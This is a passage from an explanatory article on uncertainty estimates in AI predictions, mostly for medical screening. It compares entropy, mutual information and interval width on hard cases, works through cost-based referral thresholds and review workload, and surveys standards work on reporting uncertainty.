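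Referral does not guarantee a correct answer either. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations for which the AI's prediction was uncertain. A replay of old records also cannot test whether radiologists would work differently if they saw only the harder examinations. Verboom's team is planning a prospective study.

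### Which scores reveal which hard cases

*Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) predicts tree height from satellite images. At forest borders, its intervals were wider under an ordinary training loss than under one that allows for small shifts in position. The width there therefore depended partly on how training handled the labels, not only on how variable the trees were.

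*Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) tested quantile intervals on simulated data. The intervals covered 90% of outcomes overall, but only 82% in the lowest and highest of four ranges. Intervals based on the type of distribution that generated the data showed nearly the same pattern. Even a good 90% interval leaves out the extremes, so its misses are concentrated among the most severe outcomes.

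The table combines these results with those from earlier sections.

| Hard case | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | High: rose 1.6- to 3.7-fold on indeterminate skin lesions | Low if the models agree that the answer is uncertain | Wide if the model has learned how much outcomes vary |
| Unfamiliar input | Unreliable: doubled for an unseen cancer subtype, but can approach zero far from the training data | Helpful in some image tests, but not always better than entropy | Unreliable: tree-based intervals stayed fixed in the engineering benchmark |
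| Confident error | Low by definition | Also low, because it cannot exceed total entropy | Can be narrow: even perfect 90% intervals miss one outcome in ten |
| Rare group | Low for a patient whose rare condition gets a low probability | High only if the models disagree, which they may not do even with little data | Can be too narrow, because average coverage can hide poor coverage in a group |
| Severe, rare outcome | Ignores severity: 0.29 bits for a 5% chance of melanoma | Zero if all the models give the same 5% | Ignores outcomes beyond the chosen quantiles |

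Even using all three scores would leave some confident errors among the answers, so a safety-critical system needs other checks as well.

### Thresholds when a miss costs more than a review

Entropy does not account for how serious an error would be. A lesion with a 5% probability of melanoma has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so with many entropy thresholds the system would call it benign. Suppose that a missed melanoma has a loss of 100, a review has a loss of 1, and a review always finds the melanoma. Calling the lesion benign then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for a review, so the system should refer the patient.

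Under these costs, review is worthwhile whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1%. At 1%, the entropy is just 0.08 bits. If reviewers find only 80% of melanomas, the threshold rises to 1/(100 × 0.8), or 1.25%.

A lesion with a 95% probability of melanoma also has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but if the system calls it malignant, the risk is an unnecessary biopsy. If an unnecessary biopsy costs as much as five reviews, the expected cost is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 reviews. This is less than the cost of one review, so a review before the biopsy is not worthwhile. Neither an entropy threshold nor Chow's rule with equal error costs can separate these two lesions, so the clinic needs a different limit for each kind of error.

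These limits assume calibrated probabilities, and small samples are a poor basis for correcting them. In theory, the cut-off for calling a condition present should fall from 50% to about 5% as a miss goes from being as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad. *MultiRetNet* also detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, and its best cut-off stayed between 22% and 30% over this range. The test set had only 12 patients with the condition, and a cut-off of about 22% found them all with one false alarm, so there was no reason to lower it further even when misses were treated as much worse. A larger group of patients with the condition would probably include some with lower predicted probabilities.

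If a clinic cannot agree on costs, it can set a target for the share of problems that the system must catch. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* does this for a model that checks the outlines of organs in radiotherapy plans:

1. Sort the validation outlines for one organ by uncertainty.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of outlines needing revision that the model catches among those below it.
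3. Calculate what share of all outlines falls below the same threshold.
4. Choose a threshold that meets the clinical target while keeping as many outlines as possible.
5. Repeat for each organ.

The chosen threshold then needs a test on new data, because it may fit the validation cases by chance.

### The review workload

Errors are usually rare, so most of the cases a system refers are ones it would have got right. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and a threshold flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. The system then refers 160 errors and 980 correct predictions.

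| | Flagged for review | Answered by the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Staff would review 1,140 cases, 14% of them errors. The system would answer the other 8,860 and get 40 wrong, so its error rate would fall from 2% to 0.45%. If reviewers correct only 90% of the errors they see, another 16 remain.

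A stricter threshold finds more errors, but each additional error takes more reviews to find. Suppose it flags 95% of the errors and 30% of the correct predictions. Staff would then review 3,130 cases, and 10 errors would remain among the unflagged ones. Finding the 30 extra errors takes 1,990 extra reviews, or about 66 each, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 66 times as much as a review.

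The clinic also has to check whether the threshold keeps working. A random audit of 200 of the 8,860 answered cases would find 0.9 errors on average. About 40% of such audits would find none, so an audit without errors is weak evidence of safety. Following up patients' later diagnoses would find more of the confident errors, but would take longer.

### Standards for reporting uncertainty

International standards do not yet give complete rules for reporting the uncertainty of AI predictions. The main project is ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a technical specification meant to define terms and set requirements for developing and using uncertainty methods. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2024 and gave it to a working group on functional safety and AI, but has not yet published final requirements. According to an outline from BSI,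 the British standards body, the specification will give an overview of methods and their applications before setting out the requirements.

Existing measurement standards cover regressors better than classifiers. Bilson and colleagues, who work in measurement science, explain that the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* can in principle apply to any machine-learning regressor but does not cover the uncertainty of class labels from a trained classifier. In its companion vocabulary, the word "measurement" does not apply to properties without a magnitude, such as blood group. The committee responsible is discussing a new chapter on such properties.

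One part of the guide covers yes-or-no decisions about whether a measured quantity is within a permitted range. The method gives the probability that it is. This resembles classifying a patient by whether their blood pressure is above 140 mmHg, but the method assumes a fixed rule and does not include uncertainty from training a model.

ISO 33406:2024 is more relevant to classification because it expresses uncertainty through class probabilities and entropy. It covers reference materials with qualitative properties; laboratories use these materials for comparison. The standard was written for producers of the materials, so it provides no guidance on when a hospital's AI system should refer a patient.
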